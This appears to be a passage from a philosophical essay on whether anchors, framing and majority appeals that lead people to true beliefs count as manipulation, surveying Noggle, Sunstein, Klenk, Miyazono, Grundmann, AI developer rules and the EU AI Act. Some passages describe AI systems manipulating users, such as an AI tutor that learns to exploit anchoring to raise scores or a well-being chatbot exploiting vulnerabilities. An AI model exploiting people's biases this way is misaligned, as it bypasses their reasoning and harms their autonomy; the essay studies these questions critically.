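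The account's implications are harder to accept in Werner's example of Egon. Egon is convinced that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves his own interests. He lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings, but never moves them away from what he considers ideal for them, so on this account he never manipulates anyone. If he gives in to a moment of sympathy and treats someone honestly, he leads that person away from this ideal, so his honesty counts as manipulation. We would normally expect a self-centred person to be more manipulative.

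A fact-checker could also have an odd ideal, such as that ordinary readers should believe whatever experts believe without asking for reasons. She could then use majorities, anchors or anything else that worked, and by her own standard she would be moving her readers toward the ideal. Including processes in the account doesn't rule this out if the influencer decides which processes are good.

Werner also doubts that Noggle's account gives conscientious people enough guidance. A tutor who wants to avoid manipulating his student has to ask what would be ideal for her by his own standards. If he asks only what he would want in her position, he may overlook that she wants to learn the method. If he adopts all her values, he is no longer applying his own ideals. The account doesn't specify how to combine the tutor's ideals with the student's values.

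According to Werner, Noggle's 2018 paper offers a partial solution. We should use a person's own ideals to decide whether they are guilty of acting manipulatively, but objective ideals may be better in public policy. The health service's choice of wording would then have to meet an objective standard, whatever its staff believed. Werner objects that nothing connects the two standards, and that observers would still find it hard to tell when one person is manipulating another.

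The philosopher Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard throughout. Werner objects that a person could then manipulate someone by moving her toward what both of them, after careful thought, sincerely consider ideal. A compromise would require both a guilty mind and an objective fault. This would clear the sincere racist of manipulation, but it would not count Egon's moments of honesty as manipulation either.

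Objective ideals are also more plausible for beliefs than for emotions. There is a fact about whether the quantity in case A is 100, and often a rough answer to how strongly the evidence supports a claim, but there may be no fact about exactly how angry someone should be. The speakers in cases A, B and C know the truth, so choosing between objective ideals and the speaker's own matters only if the speaker has unusual views about how people should form beliefs. The table assumes that no speaker has such views, and that each foresees and intends the cue's effect.

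| Ideal | Case A: anchor | Case B: frame | Case C: majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief is true | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| The listener attends to what is true and relevant | Manipulation, unless the tutor means to bring neglected facts to mind | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the remark is meant to keep better evidence out of view |
| Attention is in proportion to importance | Manipulation, with the same exception | Manipulation if the wording plays down the risk too much | Manipulation if the town's opinion seems more important than it is |
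| The belief matches the evidence | Manipulation, unless what the student already knew supported 100 | Manipulation if patients are more reassured than the evidence warrants | Manipulation, unless what the reader already knew supported about 0.70 |
| The belief rests on the evidence | Manipulation, even if it corrects an earlier bias | Manipulation to the extent that the wording itself reassures patients, beyond what it reveals | Manipulation to the extent that the reader overreacts, even if this corrects an earlier bias |

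## Manipulation as hidden influence or disregard for reasons

Noggle holds that a speaker manipulates a listener by trying to move him away from an ideal. On other accounts, manipulation depends on the means of influence, either how it works on the listener or why the speaker chose it. A tutor who leads his student to the right answer can still manipulate him on these accounts, because they don't depend on whether the answer is right.

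### Influence that the listener can't see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They count an influence as hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

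People can notice a cue without noticing how it influences them. The student in case A hears the number 175 but doesn't realize that it raises her estimate. Patients in case B read the wording, but few will wonder how they would have reacted to the other wording.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count an influence as hidden when people's reasonable assumptions about why it is there are wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. They think not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. Case C is borderline by this test. The reader reasonably assumes that a fact-checker mentions things because they bear on whether a claim is true, and the town's opinion does bear on it, though only weakly. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum discuss a similar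 message from the state of Minnesota, which truthfully told residents that 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes. They call it plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed the figure, because its purpose may have been hidden.

On this account, whether an influence is manipulative does not depend on whether the beliefs it produces are true. Suppose a woman plans an evening of drinking that she agrees she ought to skip. Her friends secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and she stays sober. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say the friends manipulated her, even though she made the better decision by her own standards.

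The usual objection to the hiddenness condition is that people also manipulate in the open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Sunstein demonstrates open manipulation in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He tells the interviewer that if people dislike his book he will be dispirited, that he has two children and two dogs, and that he doesn't know how he will cope. Then he announces that this was an act of manipulation. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* also rejects the condition on these grounds.

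Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that a person who sees the pressure can take it into account. If she can't resist it, it is coercion. If she can resist but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason, and the decision is still her own. This keeps the definition consistent, but it implies that a parent worn down by nagging was either coerced or persuaded, and neither word fits well. However, the objection does little to clear the speakers in cases A, B and C, because showing that manipulation need not be hidden doesn't show that hidden exploitation of a bias might be innocent.

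The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds a different version of the account, in which manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The tutor, the health service and the fact-checker would not count as manipulators on this version, because they want their listeners to believe the truth, as they appear to. They hide only their reason for choosing a particular means.

### Influence that leaves no room for reflection

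In *Defining Manipulation*, the first chapter of his book on the subject, Sunstein (2025) doubts that any single definition covers every case. His main proposal is that manipulation is trickery that fails to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Making someone feel guilty may manipulate them without tricking them, so he also offers a broader version that replaces "trickery" with "influence". He admits that this version is a little too broad, because condescending to people fails to respect that capacity but doesn't necessarily manipulate them.

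Sunstein says explicitly that an influence can be manipulative even when its result is good. For example, a doctor can manipulate a patient into having an operation the patient needs. Sunstein is therefore wary of Noggle's later definition, according to which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, but he adds that the two views would start to converge if mistakes of process also counted.

His examples cover all three kinds of cue. A lawyer who mentions a company's $1 billion annual revenue to get jurors to award higher damages is manipulating them with an anchor. The tutor uses 175 in the same way, although he is aiming at the correct figure.

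Sunstein thinks framing can be mildly manipulative, as when a doctor tells a patient that a drug will halve her annual risk of a stroke, knowing that she would be less impressed to hear that it cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. He also considers officials who tell people they will lose $1,000 a year if they don't conserve energy, instead of saying they could gain $1,000 if they do. He sees a good argument that this is not manipulation, because people can still assess the overall effect. The health service in case B is closer to these officials than to the doctor, because it gives the absolute figure, so patients can still assess the risk.

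Sunstein thinks truthful reports of what other people do or think are not manipulation, since they can be part of reflection. He therefore disagrees with Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum about messages like Minnesota's. The disagreement is partly about psychology, since Sunstein allows that the charge of manipulation would be more reasonable if social information worked by bypassing deliberation, but he finds the evidence for this unclear. In case C, evidence accounts for at most 23% of the reader's shift, so Sunstein's defence only partly covers the fact-checker. He also says that manipulation comes in degrees.

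Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, reaches a similar test by distinguishing manipulation, which interferes with how a person's judgment works, from deception, which gives that judgment false data. He describes manipulation as intentionally influencing someone in a predictable direction by means that compromise good judgment.

In his example, a drug company makes its tranquilliser pills blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers come to believe, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which are otherwise identical. The company has said nothing untrue, since a colour is neither true nor false, but it has manipulated its customers' judgment.

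If the blue pills really were stronger, buyers would have a true belief, but they would have reached it through the same association between a colour and a feeling. By Cohen's test, the company would still be manipulating them, and the tutor's use of an anchor would also be manipulation. Cohen, however, thinks that much manipulation is morally unproblematic and considers the choice of blue perfectly legitimate.

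Tests based on reflection may count too many kinds of influence as manipulation. Teachers use vivid stories, and road-safety campaigns show crashes to drivers who already know that texting while driving is dangerous. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask their listeners to imagine how it would feel to be treated the same way. None of these methods relies mainly on argument, and it would be strange to call them all manipulation. Cohen doubts that purely rational persuasion exists outside fields such as logic and mathematics.

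Sunstein answers that some decisions shouldn't be purely deliberative. A girl who cries sincerely because her mother is going to miss the school play shows her mother how much the play matters to her, whereas a girl who fakes the tears is manipulating her mother. The distinction is sensible, but it requires judging which feelings suit the situation, which brings back the kind of ideal Noggle uses. It also doesn't help the tutor, because the student can learn nothing about the quantity from his number unless she takes it as a hint, and as a hint it is misleading.

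### Influence that isn't meant to track reasons

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues against the idea that manipulation must bypass or subvert reason. His most extreme example is James's arguments to Jacques. In another, a severely depressed patient can't bring herself to make a decision that her considered judgment supports, and her doctor words the options so that a framing effect leads her to make it. Gorin says the frame acts as a proxy for her rational capacities, but he still counts the case as manipulation.

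His own account, in another paper from 2014, is that manipulators typically intend people to behave in ways that they, the manipulators, "do not believe to be supported by reasons". This explains what James did wrong if he didn't think Jacques had good reason to kill himself. The arguments may have been sound, but James wasn't using them to guide Jacques toward what Jacques had reason to do.

If we apply that standard to the conclusion, none of the speakers in cases A, B and C looks like a manipulator, because each thinks good reasons support the belief. But Gorin says only that manipulators "typically" have this intention, and he calls the depressed patient's doctor a manipulator even though the doctor also thinks reasons support the decision.

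The alternative is to apply the standard to the means and ask whether the speaker intends the influence to track reasons, so that the listener's belief would change if the reasons did. The answer for case A depends on whether we include the tutor in the process. If the correct value were 120 instead of 100, he would name 225 instead of 175, and the student would settle on 120:

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 225 = 120

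The student's answer tracks the truth only because the tutor keeps adjusting the anchor. The anchoring effect does not depend on what is true, since 175 would pull her just as hard if her first guess of 50 had been right. If the tutor were wrong about the quantity, she would make the same mistake and have no way to notice it from her own reasoning. Similarly, a fact-checker who cites majority opinion only when a claim is true makes her readers' beliefs track the truth without helping them work out for themselves what is true.

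Whether these cases are manipulation on Gorin's account therefore depends on who has to track the reasons. If it is enough for the speaker to track them, a well-informed speaker can use almost any cue without manipulating. If the listener has to respond to them, the anchor is manipulation, and the other two cues are manipulation to the extent that they work by something other than the evidence they give.

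### Indifference to the listener's reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) identifies manipulation by why the speaker chose a method of influence. A manipulator chooses a method to achieve a certain effect, but not to reveal reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do or believe what reasons support, and to do so because she recognises those reasons.

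*Interpersonal Manipulation* presents an earlier version of the view, which can be used as a test. Klenk holds there that a speaker is manipulating if they would have used the same method had it revealed no reasons, even if it does happen to reveal them.

The tutor fails the check because he chose 175 knowing it would shift the student's estimate. Klenk used to call the manipulator's attitude "carelessness" but dropped the word because it suggested laziness. "Indifference" describes the tutor better, since he worked out exactly which number to use.

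The health service may have reported the rate of side effects so that patients could judge the risk for themselves, and by Klenk's test that choice is not manipulation. But it picked the positive wording because that wording reassures people, which is manipulation by the same test, even though the statement as a whole is informative. The fact-checker manipulates the reader if she would have mentioned the neighbours even had their opinion been worthless as evidence; otherwise she does not, however strongly the reader reacts.

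Klenk's test works better for ordinary teaching than a test based on reflection. Emotions and pictures can reveal reasons, so a teacher who shows photographs of a crash to make students appreciate a real danger isn't manipulating them. The teacher would be manipulating them if she were willing to use the same photographs to frighten them about anything at all. Klenk also doesn't require the speaker to care about the listener's wider goals. A marketer who doesn't care what passers-by want from life can still put up a poster listing a medicine's actual benefits without manipulating them.

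The account also covers systems that have no intentions. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which selects videos to keep people watching, whether or not the videos give them any reason to watch. An AI tutor that learned to use anchors because they raised students' scores would also count as manipulative. Klenk recognises the risk that the account classifies too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

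### Telling the listener about the cue

Suppose the tutor says, "I am showing you a high number because people guess too low." He has disclosed the cue and given the student a reason to raise her estimate, but no reason to raise it by any particular amount.

For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, the tutor's disclosure ends the manipulation, because nothing important is hidden any more. For Sunstein it removes the trickery, but his own example of a guilt trip shows that openness doesn't always prevent manipulation. More importantly, the student can now decide whether to use the number as a correction. Klenk's verdict depends on why the tutor spoke up. He is revealing a reason if he wanted her to understand the error in her guesses, but if he did so because he had found that students go along more readily with a tutor who seems open, he is as indifferent to revealing reasons as before.

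Evidence suggests that cues often work even when people are told about them. In a 2015 experiment, the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had default answers, which the researchers disclosed to some participants beforehand and to others afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The defaults still influenced what people chose. This fits the finding from *Emotion Beyond Bias*, reported earlier, that people are about equally susceptible to a nudge whether or not they know about it.

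There is similar evidence for anchors, which affect estimates, whereas defaults affect choices. In 1996 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues reported that people found it hard to avoid anchoring even when warned about it. The tutor's sentence might do more than a general warning because it also gives the direction of the student's error, but these experiments didn't test warnings of that kind.

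If disclosure barely weakens a cue's effect, a speaker who wants people to believe the truth loses little by being open and has a poor excuse for hiding the cue. But the finding also raises a problem for the hiddenness account, because people can know about an anchor without being able to discount it. If the student hears the tutor's explanation and the number still raises her estimate by the same amount through the same bias, it is odd that one short sentence should stop this from being manipulation. The account works only if she can use what she has learned.

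Suppose disclosure does weaken the anchor, halving the weight the student gives to the number from 0.4 to 0.2, and she makes no other correction. Her estimate then rises only from 50 to 75, and the tutor has to find another way to get her to 100, such as teaching her the method.

| Account | Case A: anchor | Case B: frame | Case C: majority | Does disclosure change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
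| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Manipulation | Manipulation if patients can't easily see why the service chose the wording | Borderline | Yes |
| Sunstein | Manipulation | Probably not | Not manipulation, unless the remark mostly bypasses reflection | Often, but open influence can still manipulate |
| Cohen | Manipulation | Manipulation to the extent that the wording distorts judgment | Manipulation to the extent that the reader overreacts | Only if it restores good judgment |
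| Gorin, if the speaker's tracking is enough | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | No |
| Gorin, if the listener must respond to reasons | Manipulation | Partly | Partly | Only if the listener then responds to the reasons |
| Klenk | Manipulation | Manipulation in the choice of wording | Depends on why she mentioned the majority | Only if the speaker's purpose is to reveal reasons |

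### A speaker who cares only about the conclusion

Reasons-based accounts differ on whether a speaker is manipulative if she cares a great deal about the truth but not at all about the listener's grounds for belief. An example is a fact-checker who checks every claim carefully and never promotes a false one. She gets readers to accept the true ones with evidence, appeals to majority opinion or a catchy tune, depending on what works.

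According to Klenk, caring about the outcome but not the process seems manipulative, while the reverse does not. The fact-checker's concern for truth is a concern about outcomes, so on this view she is manipulating her readers.

This holds even when her best tool is the evidence. Klenk describes a politician who discovers that voters care about the environment and wins them over with good arguments for protecting it, although she doesn't care about it herself. He counts her as a manipulator. By the same reasoning, two fact-checkers could publish identical pages of evidence, and only the one who would have used a catchy tune if it worked better would be manipulating anyone. It is hard to accept that her readers were manipulated, since they have everything they need to judge the claim. The charge is more plausible as a criticism of her general policy, since the two fact-checkers will act differently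 once evidence stops persuading people.

Klenk says he is unsure whether a similar case is manipulation. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and Klenk stipulates that ample evidence supports this choice, but Bart trusts only sources that point the other way. Bart also loves donkeys and firmly believes that anyone associated with them belongs in office. Kelly knows this, so he appeals to the donkey, the symbol of Biden's party. The indifference view seems to imply that this is manipulation, because Kelly chose the donkey because it would work, and it doesn't help Bart to recognise any of the evidence.

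Gorin's account can excuse the fact-checker if she need only believe that the reasons support the conclusion. His example of the depressed patient seems to count against this, since he calls the doctor's framing manipulative even though it leads to the right decision. The patient's own considered judgment already supported that decision, and the frame only helped her act on it, whereas the reader in case C has no such judgment in favour of the claim. If the doctor is manipulating his patient, it is hard to see why the fact-checker isn't manipulating her reader.

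### The rules that AI developers have written

Some AI developers have also adopted process tests. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments, and not to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a warning sign, much as the hiddenness account would.

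The constitution makes no exception for accurate conclusions. It permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal itself is accurate and relevant, so a true conclusion is not enough. An AI tutor that followed these rules couldn't use the anchor in case A just because 100 is the right answer. An AI fact-checker could report the town's opinion as evidence, but not to exploit the reader's tendency to conform.

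The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and listed psychological manipulation and selective emphasis among the ways of steering. Like Anthropic's rule, this rule made no exception for steering toward accurate conclusions, but the words "of its own" make it less strict. A student who asks an AI tutor to correct her guesses by any means it likes has made the correction her own agenda, so the rule might not prohibit the anchor. It could still cover the wording in case B as selective emphasis, if the assistant chose that wording to serve an aim the patient didn't share.

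## Accounts that turn on truth, knowledge or benefit

Anthropic's rules, like the accounts based on hidden influence or on reasons, judge a cue by how it works on the listener. Some philosophers, and European lawmakers, also consider where the listener ends up. A good result might do any of three things:

- stop the influence from being manipulation;
- make the influence permissible, whether or not it is manipulation; or
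- make the resulting belief knowledge.

An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others. The nurse who flirted with a patient to get him to take his heart medicine may have acted permissibly and still manipulated him. Someone can also learn a fact through an influence that nobody should have used.

### Barnhill's self-interest condition

Barnhill thinks that Noggle's account counts too many influences as manipulation. In one of her invented examples, the adviser Karl Rove wants President George W. Bush to approve torture and invade Iraq, and tells him that looking tough will help him win re-election. If Rove thinks that nobody should start a war to win an election, he is moving Bush away from an ideal Rove holds, which is manipulation on Noggle's account. Barnhill thinks Rove is only advising a man who wants to be re-elected. She contrasts him with a father who thinks his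 daughter's trip to Brazil costs too much, and who gets her to cancel it by making her feel excessively guilty about worrying her parents. That is manipulation, and the obvious difference is that the father's influence works against his daughter's interests.

It would be simplest to say that an influence is manipulation only if the person ends up acting against her own interests. Barnhill rejects this because the nurse manipulates the patient for his own good. Her definition depends instead on what usually happens. One person manipulates another by intentionally and directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the manipulator's ideals for them, in a way that:

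1. is typically not in her self-interest; or
2. is likely not to be in her self-interest in the present context.

The word "directly" excludes drugging someone into agreement. Clause 2 covers an adviser who secretly works for Bush's opponent and stirs up Bush's competitive malice because voters will dislike it, even though that malice usually serves Bush well. An influence is outside the definition only if the way the person falls short is good for her both typically and in the case at hand.

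The tutor in case A therefore manipulates the student if he thinks estimates should rest on relevant facts. People who let an irrelevant number move their estimates usually end up worse off, as buyers do when a seller opens with a high price. The student benefits this time only because her tutor knows the answer.

The verdict on cases B and C depends on how we describe the way the listener falls short. Being reassured by a health service's choice of words may typically be good for patients, if most of the treatments it offers are safe, but being reassured by anyone's choice of words typically isn't, because salespeople also choose words that reassure. Similarly, going along with one's neighbours is often sensible, but believing a claim much more firmly than the evidence warrants is not. Barnhill's definition doesn't settle these cases because she has no rule for choosing between broad and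 narrow descriptions.

Klenk summarises Barnhill's later, published version as requiring that manipulation hurt the target's self-interest. If true beliefs are good for the people who hold them, none of the three speakers would be manipulating anyone under that stronger condition. But the nurse wouldn't be either, and the nurse's case was Barnhill's original reason for avoiding such a condition.

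### The harm threshold in the EU's AI Act

European law also combines a test of process with a test of results. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by a German regulator. The ban covers marketing or using a system if:

1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
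2. these are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
3. this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Producing a true belief gives little protection under clauses 1 and 2. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, among other weaknesses. The Commission counts interference with how people form beliefs as a possible impairment. It also cites a consumer-law ruling that accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

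Clause 3 would exempt most cues that lead people to the truth. The relevant harms are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic, and the Commission expects many systems to fall below the threshold even if they use manipulative techniques. The Commission would still call a harmless system of this kind manipulative, but the Act doesn't ban it. An AI tutor that used the anchor in case A would probably be an example.

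The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices state that a practice can be banned even if nobody intends harm. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) suggests instead that the guidelines could permit manipulation for the user's benefit, because the provider or deployer must intend significant harm. But the Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider means to keep users healthy. If it exploits their vulnerabilities and some of them foreseeably exercise until they have a heart attack, the ban can apply. Whether manipulation for the user's benefit is allowed therefore depends on whether significant harm is likely.

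The Commission treats lawful persuasion as a separate category. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises it, a system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it must explain its objectives and how it works. This exemption depends on openness, whether or not the user benefits. The speakers in cases A, B and C don't explain their cues, so AI systems in their place would have to rely on the lack of significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

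The ban also requires an effect on behaviour. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised an earlier draft of the Act for this requirement, because a system could change people's preferences long before it affected anything they did. The final text still focuses on behaviour. A reader who adopts a belief and never acts on it has probably not made the kind of decision the Act protects.

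### Veritism and epistemic paternalism

A defender of bias cues could concede that using them is manipulation but argue that the better beliefs they produce justify it. In a 1991 article, the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed this kind of justification as "epistemic paternalism". A standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury. The jurors haven't agreed to this, but the judge expects them to reach a more accurate verdict without the information.

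Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, defines it partly by interference with people's freedom. The judge restricts what the jurors can find out, but a bias cue usually doesn't restrict people in this way. The patients in case B can still look up the side effects, and the reader in case C can still look for evidence. The philosopher Kengo Miyazono therefore treats nudges toward better beliefs as a weaker form of epistemic paternalism, and counts it as an advantage that they leave people free to inquire.

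The simplest argument for such nudges comes from veritism, the view that true belief is the basic epistemic good and that rationality and understanding matter only as means to it. On this view, a cue that makes a true belief more likely does what good reasoning is supposed to do. A strict veritist therefore has no epistemic objection to the tutor's anchor unless it leads the student to more false beliefs later.

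But veritism is a view about what makes beliefs good, and it doesn't settle what one person may do to another to produce them. A veritist could accept that the student's answer is as good as it would have been after a lesson, and still hold that the tutor had no right to produce it that way. People who value understanding for its own sake will reject even the claim that the answer is as good.

The philosopher Emma Bullock raises a different worry, that epistemic paternalism turns out to be ordinary paternalism. The health service in case B presumably wants patients to believe that the treatment is safe so that they will accept it and be healthier. If so, the benefit to their health has to justify the wording, and the accuracy of their beliefs is only a means. Cases A and C are purer examples of epistemic paternalism, since the tutor and the fact-checker want only a correct belief.

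### Miyazono's two conditions

Miyazono looks for a justification that doesn't depend on veritism. He starts from the objection that nudged beliefs are irrational. A defender of nudged choices can often admit that they are irrational and point to their benefits, as when a default leads someone to save for retirement. That answer is less attractive for beliefs, because the purpose of epistemic paternalism is to improve them, and an irrational belief seems defective.

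He accepts that nudged beliefs are often irrational, but argues that a nudge is justifiable if it meets two conditions:

- **Veridicality:** the person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
- **Not more irrationality:** the person is not more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

Neither condition is enough alone, because a nudge that meets only the veridicality condition brings an epistemic loss along with its gain, and one that meets only the other brings no gain. A nudge that meets both brings a gain in truth without a loss in rationality. Miyazono offers the conditions as jointly sufficient, so a nudge that fails one of them could still be justifiable on other grounds.

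Case B is close to his main example, which uses the vaccine wordings that Altay and Mercier tested. Suppose that 60% of patients conclude that the treatment is safe when told that 999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects, and 45% when told that 1 in 1,000 does. If no patient is persuaded only by the second wording, the patients fall into three groups.

| Patients | Share | Conclusion after the positive wording | Conclusion after the negative wording |
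|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured by the figure itself | 45% | Safe | Safe |
| Swayed by the wording | 15% | Safe | Not safe |
| Worried by the figure itself | 40% | Not safe | Not safe |

Since the treatment is safe, the positive wording raises a patient's chance of a true belief from 45% to 60%, which meets the veridicality condition. It also meets the condition about irrationality, because the wording determines what 15% of patients believe whichever version they hear, so avoiding the positive version would not make any of them more rational.

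Miyazono leaves open whether real patients behave like this. Altay and Mercier tested only supporters of vaccination, so there is little evidence that the wording would give a doubtful patient a true belief. The result also depends on the treatment. If the service used the positive wording for an unsafe drug, the same 15% of patients would move from a true belief to a false one.

The negative wording may be too lenient a comparison. Suppose the service could give both figures, and that only 5% of patients would then have a belief that depended on presentation. Choosing the positive wording would triple that share and fail the condition about irrationality. Miyazono replies that a patient who hears a neutral wording, if there is such a thing, may still be sensitive to framing, in the sense that she would have judged differently if the service had worded the figure differently. But a patient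 who is sensitive in that sense remains so whatever the service tells her, so no choice of wording could fail the condition. Miyazono acknowledges that philosophers might dispute whether this is the relevant sense.

Case A fails. Miyazono himself mentions using a random low number to correct people who overestimate how often vaccines have caused accidents. Such an anchor might make true beliefs more likely, but the speaker could avoid its influence by not mentioning a number. The same is true of the tutor's 175, unless some other anchor would have affected the student anyway.

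The result in case C depends on whether the reader's starting belief was rational. If 0.30 matched his evidence, the fact-checker has replaced a rational belief with one that overshoots the Bayesian benchmark, so her remark fails Miyazono's condition. If he was at 0.30 only because he ignored good evidence, his belief was already irrational, so her remark can't make an irrational belief more likely, and it passes. The condition concerns only how likely a belief is to be irrational, not how irrational it is or how many mistakes led to it. It therefore allows a speaker to use one bias against another.

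The conditions also compare a nudge only with its absence. Miyazono considers the objection that another intervention might be better, such as withholding information about rare side effects, which could leave people with rational beliefs based on the remaining evidence. He answers that withholding information restricts free inquiry and may feed conspiracy theories, and that officials would still have to frame the remaining information. This is a reasonable defence of the health service, but he seems to grant that a nudge meeting both conditions could be unjustified if a clearly better alternative existed. If so, the conditions are not quite sufficient. A fact-checker who could persuade a biased reader by explaining the evidence more clearly should do that, even if citing the reader's neighbours would meet both conditions.

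### Political Loyalty

Most philosophers think knowledge requires more than true belief, because a lucky guess can also be true. Goldman sometimes uses "knowledge" in a weak sense, meaning only true belief, and in that sense the listeners in cases A, B and C all have it. In a passage of Plato's *Gorgias* that Piedrahita and Vermaire quote, Gorgias tells Socrates that courtroom rhetoric produces only belief, not knowledge.

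Grundmann argues that someone can gain knowledge in a stronger sense through a nudge that gives them no reasons. In his main example, Political Loyalty, John, the charismatic leader of a political party, commits a murder, and a court finds him guilty on overwhelming evidence. His party's members know the evidence, but they are loyal to him and distrust the verdict. Alicia, the court's public relations manager, decides to counter their biases with another. She describes the trial in a way that makes John seem unsympathetic and suspicious, and picks official photographs in which he looks ugly. Most members come to believe that he is guilty. Grundmann asks whether one of them, Mia, now knows that he is.

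There are two reasons to deny that Mia knows John is guilty. The first concerns basing, the relation between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it. Mia has good evidence of John's guilt, but she believes he is guilty because she has come to dislike him. The second is that her belief seems too lucky, since people who go by their feelings about a defendant can easily condemn someone innocent.

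Grundmann answers the worry about luck with a safety condition. A belief is safe if the method that produced it yields only true beliefs in the actual world and in relevantly similar situations that could easily have arisen. He assumes for the sake of argument that knowledge is simply safe belief. This would also answer the worry about basing, since a belief could then be knowledge without being based on evidence.

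Whether Mia's belief is safe depends on what we count as her method. If the method is "believing whatever the framing suggests", it isn't safe, because people also use framing to promote falsehoods. Grundmann proposes to include Mia's surroundings in the method, so that it becomes something like "forming beliefs when Alicia steers them". That method is safe if Alicia steers people only to the truth.

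Grundmann supports this with a story about the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from a grandfather clock. The clock works on even days of the month, but on odd days a demon stops it at 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell always forms a true belief, and nothing in his head differs from one day to the next, but Grundmann thinks Russell knows the time only on even days. If that is right, the reliability of a method can depend on something outside the person who uses it. Grundmann admits that not everyone agrees.

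For a nudge to produce knowledge, the person doing the nudging typically has to meet three requirements:

- She is knowledgeable about the subject.
- She is epistemically benevolent, meaning that she wants the other person to believe the truth.
- Her nudging is systematic and effective.

If Alicia had tossed a coin to decide whether to make John look guilty or innocent, Mia could easily have ended up with a false belief, so she wouldn't know that John is guilty. Grundmann adds that Mia must not have undefeated evidence against her belief or the way she formed it. If she read in a newspaper that Alicia had chosen the ugliest photographs, she might lose her knowledge, unless she also learned that Alicia does this only to guilty people.

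He concludes that nudging can produce knowledge if knowledge is safe belief and the method includes the person doing the nudging. He describes Alicia's technique as one of the "manipulative nudges that bypass the nudgee's reasoning altogether", and treats whether anyone should use such nudges as a separate question. So even if Mia knows that John is guilty, Alicia may still have manipulated her or treated her improperly.

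The three requirements give different results in cases A, B and C than the tests of manipulation do. The tutor knows the answer and wants the student to believe it, but he may not be able to produce that belief dependably. The student could easily have given the anchor more or less weight, and the same question would then have led her to a wrong answer. Her belief that the answer is 100 therefore isn't safe, so even on Grundmann's generous assumptions she has a true belief but doesn't know the answer.

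If the fact-checker cites majorities only for claims she has carefully checked, and readers reliably respond by accepting those claims, a reader who accepts one may know that it is true. If she cites every local majority, he doesn't know, because the same method would often have given him a false belief. Similarly, whether the health service's patients know that the treatment is safe depends on how the service words its announcements about dangerous treatments. Neither readers nor patients can tell from the cue whether they have gained knowledge.

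### Can someone know without using the evidence?

Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), in a reply to Grundmann, agree that nudges can produce knowledge but reject his explanation. They first ask how to describe the method. Alicia might be reliable when she influences beliefs about trials but not when she influences what people eat, or reliable with photographs but not with other techniques. Each description gives the method a different degree of reliability, and Grundmann has no principled way to choose among them. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects any theory that makes knowledge depend on the reliability of a type of process. Barnhill's definition has a similar problem because it refers to "ways" of falling short that are typically against someone's interests.

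Their second objection is that Grundmann's assumptions make knowledge too easy to acquire. Mia has evidence, but if knowledge is just safe belief, a reliable nudger could give knowledge to someone without evidence. Matheson and Joly Chock compare this person to Norman, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman has reliable clairvoyant powers that he doesn't know about. These powers give him the true belief that the president is in New York, but he is aware of no reason to hold it. Most people hesitate to say that he is justified in believing it.

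The third objection uses a variation on Political Loyalty in which Alicia's campaign fails with everyone except Mia. Grundmann requires nudging to be effective, so because the other members didn't change their minds, it seems that Mia can't know that John is guilty. Matheson and Joly Chock think it is unfair for her to lose her knowledge for that reason.

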